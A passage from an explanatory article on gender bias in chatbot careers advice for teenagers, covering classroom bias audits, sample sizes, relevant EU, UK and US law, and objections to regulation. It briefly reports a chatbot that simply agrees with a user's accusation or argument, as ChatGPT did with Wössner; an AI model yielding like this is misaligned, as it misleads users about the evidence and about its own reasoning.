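Answers were also about half as long after the launch. Shorter answers have room for fewer options, which could make omissions worse if the model drops apprenticeships more often for girls. But the model could also drop needless warnings about being a woman in engineering. The teen version may not have caused the change, since OpenAI could have altered the underlying model between the two rounds of testing.

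### What parents, schools and careers advisers can do

In Axios' *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens* (2024), Tracy Pizzo Frey of Common Sense Media advises parents to use chatbots together with their teenagers and discuss bias. She warns that progress on obvious stereotypes can hide subtler ones. A parent who knows that a daughter loves building things may ask why engineering is missing from the careers a chatbot suggests to her. But the parent also sees only one answer and can't compare it with those other teenagers get.

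A class can detect bias more easily than a single pupil can by pooling the answers it gets. The teacher invents a student with top marks in mathematics and biology and writes two versions of a careers question, one from a girl and one from a boy. Pupils send both versions in new chats with memory off, then count how often engineering comes first in each case. Because the student is invented, nobody has to reveal anything personal.

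The class needs a fair number of answers to tell a real gap from chance. Suppose the model puts engineering first for 60% of boys and 40% of girls, and the class observes exactly those shares. If 30 pupils each send both versions once, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 25 points, so it could easily be due to chance. If each pupil sends both versions four times, the class has 120 answers per version and the margin falls to about 12 points. Reliably detecting a gap of only five points would take roughly 1,600 answers per version, a task better suited to a group of schools or a national careers service.

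Asking a chatbot what it assumed about a user is an unreliable way to uncover bias. Models in *Reading Between the Prompts* almost never named the group they had inferred, and a chatbot may simply agree with an accusation. Wössner describes asking ChatGPT for research on whether gendered language strengthens stereotypes. ChatGPT first listed equal numbers of papers on each side, then accepted her argument that most of the evidence supported one side. A girl who asks "Did you suggest nursing because I'm a girl?" may get an apology or a denial, and neither would show what caused the suggestion.

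More practical questions would be "Which of my interests does each suggestion fit?" and "What other routes are there, including paid ones?" The first lets her check the suggestions against what she wrote, and the second may bring up an apprenticeship that the original answer left out. Neither question removes the bias, but asking them gives her more to choose from.

Young users can check a chatbot's advice against official data. In the United States, the *Occupational Outlook Handbook* lists pay and entry requirements for hundreds of occupations, and the College Scorecard lists universities' costs and their graduates' earnings. Discover Uni provides course data for the United Kingdom. Typical pay figures include experienced workers, so someone applying for a first job should look for entry-level figures. Where statistics separate women's pay from men's, a young woman should use the combined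 figure or the men's, because using the women's figure could build the existing pay gap into her own pay request.

No such data exist for advice about a jealous boyfriend, and a careers adviser can't settle that question either. But a trusted adult or a specialist helpline can hear more of the story and disagree with the chatbot.

Wössner recommends that teachers show pupils how to write specific prompts, check sources and question a chatbot's answers. This is sensible, but her article doesn't report a trial of it. Researchers could base a trial on the essay experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which students seemed not to notice that a model was biased. They could teach half of a new group to test a model's answers, then compare how many in each half notice the bias. They would also need to include an even-handed model, because pupils who learn to expect bias might reject good advice,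 such as a suggestion of nursing to a girl whom it would suit.

### How the law treats advice

Laws on discrimination by AI mostly concern decisions about people. In the EU's AI Act, the strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those classed as high-risk, largely based on their purpose. The same model can therefore count as high-risk or not depending on who uses it and why.

| Area | Generally high-risk | Not listed as high-risk |
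|---|---|---|
| Education | Deciding which applicants a university admits | Suggesting to a pupil where to apply |
| Work | Filtering or ranking job applicants | Suggesting to an applicant what salary to request |
| Money | Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Suggesting to a person how much to borrow |

The high-risk list includes systems that assess what level of education a person will receive or be able to access. A guidance tool could count as high-risk if a school used its output to place pupils on courses, but probably not if a pupil got the same advice on their own phone.

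Other parts of the AI Act could apply to advice more directly. It bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age in a way that materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban can apply without intent, but a slightly stereotyped list of careers would probably not meet the other conditions. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess systemic risks, which the Act defines broadly enough to include effects on fundamental rights. That could cover discrimination in advice to millions of people, though the Act does not prescribe a test for it.

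The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring someone to look for bias across many users. Online platforms and search engines that the European Commission designates as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess and reduce risks to non-discrimination and children's rights. They must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. But the law's categories fit chatbots, which write their own answers, less well than they fit services that spread users' posts or search the web. A chatbot's search function may count as a search engine, but it is unclear whether the duties would then cover all the chatbot's advice.

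Equality law depends less on the technology used. EU directives prohibit discrimination based on sex or ethnic origin in access to vocational guidance, in both the public and private sectors. Careers advice fits that term well, but it is less certain that a general chatbot counts as vocational guidance, or that a worse answer amounts to unequal access. A separate directive prohibits sex discrimination in goods and services but excludes education and media content.

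In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits service providers from giving someone worse service because of sex or race, and its definition of employment services includes vocational guidance. Its rules on services do not protect under-18s from age discrimination. Under those rules, a 16-year-old girl could object to getting worse advice than a boy because of her sex, but not to getting worse advice than a 30-year-old because of her age. She would first need facts from which a court could infer discrimination, which an audit might provide but a single answer rarely would.

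An American rule addresses biased guidance most directly. Regulations under Title IX, the law against sex discrimination in federally funded education, apply to counselling as well as admissions. If a school's counselling test or other instrument leads to a substantially disproportionate number of one sex taking a course, the school must make sure that the cause is not discrimination in the instrument. A school that adopted a chatbot for guidance could well have to make this check. The rule would not help a pupil who used ChatGPT at home, because the duty falls on the school.

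Newer American chatbot laws instead overwhelmingly target emotional harms such as dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking. JCOTS counts 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, ten of them with specific provisions for minors.

Consumer law mainly governs how companies promote and supply products. EU and American rules prohibit misleading practices, so a company that advertised "unbiased careers advice" could be liable if tests showed that the advice was biased. The EU rules protect decisions about buying and using products, which could include taking out a loan that a chatbot promotes but would not usually include a student's choice to drop physics. The EU's new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. According to its preamble, discrimination or purely financial loss does not by itself create liability under the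 directive.

### What international bodies and charities recommend

UN Women wants governments and companies to consider gender equality at every stage, from an AI system's design to its use. Carmo reports that only 24 of 138 countries mentioned gender in their national AI strategies, and only 18 included substantive measures. Mentioning gender doesn't guarantee that anyone tests a chatbot, but a government that overlooks the issue is less likely to require testing. UNICEF's guidance on AI and children includes fairness and non-discrimination among its requirements for governments and companies. Most of the young people who responded to Plan International's survey thought AI companies did too little to protect them.

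Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to give independent researchers access to its products before and after release, and to share the results of its own safety tests. JCOTS recommends that legislators require transparency, because voluntary commitments by social media companies were largely ineffective. To address stereotyped advice, companies could usefully be required to publish how their models' answers to girls and boys differ at several ages, along with the test questions and the number of answers.

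### Objections to stronger protection

Age checks reduce users' privacy. According to Common Sense Media, OpenAI's age estimates draw on conversation topics, usage patterns and when people are active. Document checks can be more accurate, but they require people to hand over identity information to use an ordinary chatbot. The Digital Services Act accounts for this problem in its duty to protect minors, which does not oblige platforms to process additional personal data to find out who is a minor.

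Testing for stereotypes requires much less personal information. An auditor can invent a girl and a boy as test users, so a company could check its teen version without learning any real user's gender. Correcting the bias wouldn't require better age checks either, because adult women also benefit when a model stops assuming what women want.

Audits take work, but a large company can manage the number of answers they require. The design described earlier, with two genders and two ages, needs 1,600 answers per question. Fifty questions would take 80,000 answers, as many as the Harvard and MIT researchers collected in their second study. Rating that many answers for tone and omissions is harder. A small firm that builds an app on another company's model could reuse the developer's results, but would still need to check the effects of its own instructions and memory settings.

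The most serious objection to restrictions is that they could deprive teenagers of useful help. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to turn off teenagers' access until independent tests confirm that the safety features work. In OpenAI's announcement of the teen version, Racquel Gibson, a mathematics teacher in Miami, points out that some students have nobody at home who can help with schoolwork. Often, nobody at home can help with university applications either. A ban would harm these students more than those whose parents can help.

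A narrower rule could have a similar effect if companies responded by making their advice vague. A chatbot that told every 17-year-old to "explore your interests" would show no disparity, but neither the girl nor the boy would learn about the apprenticeship. An audit should also check how many relevant options each answer contains and whether it includes costs, entry requirements and deadlines.
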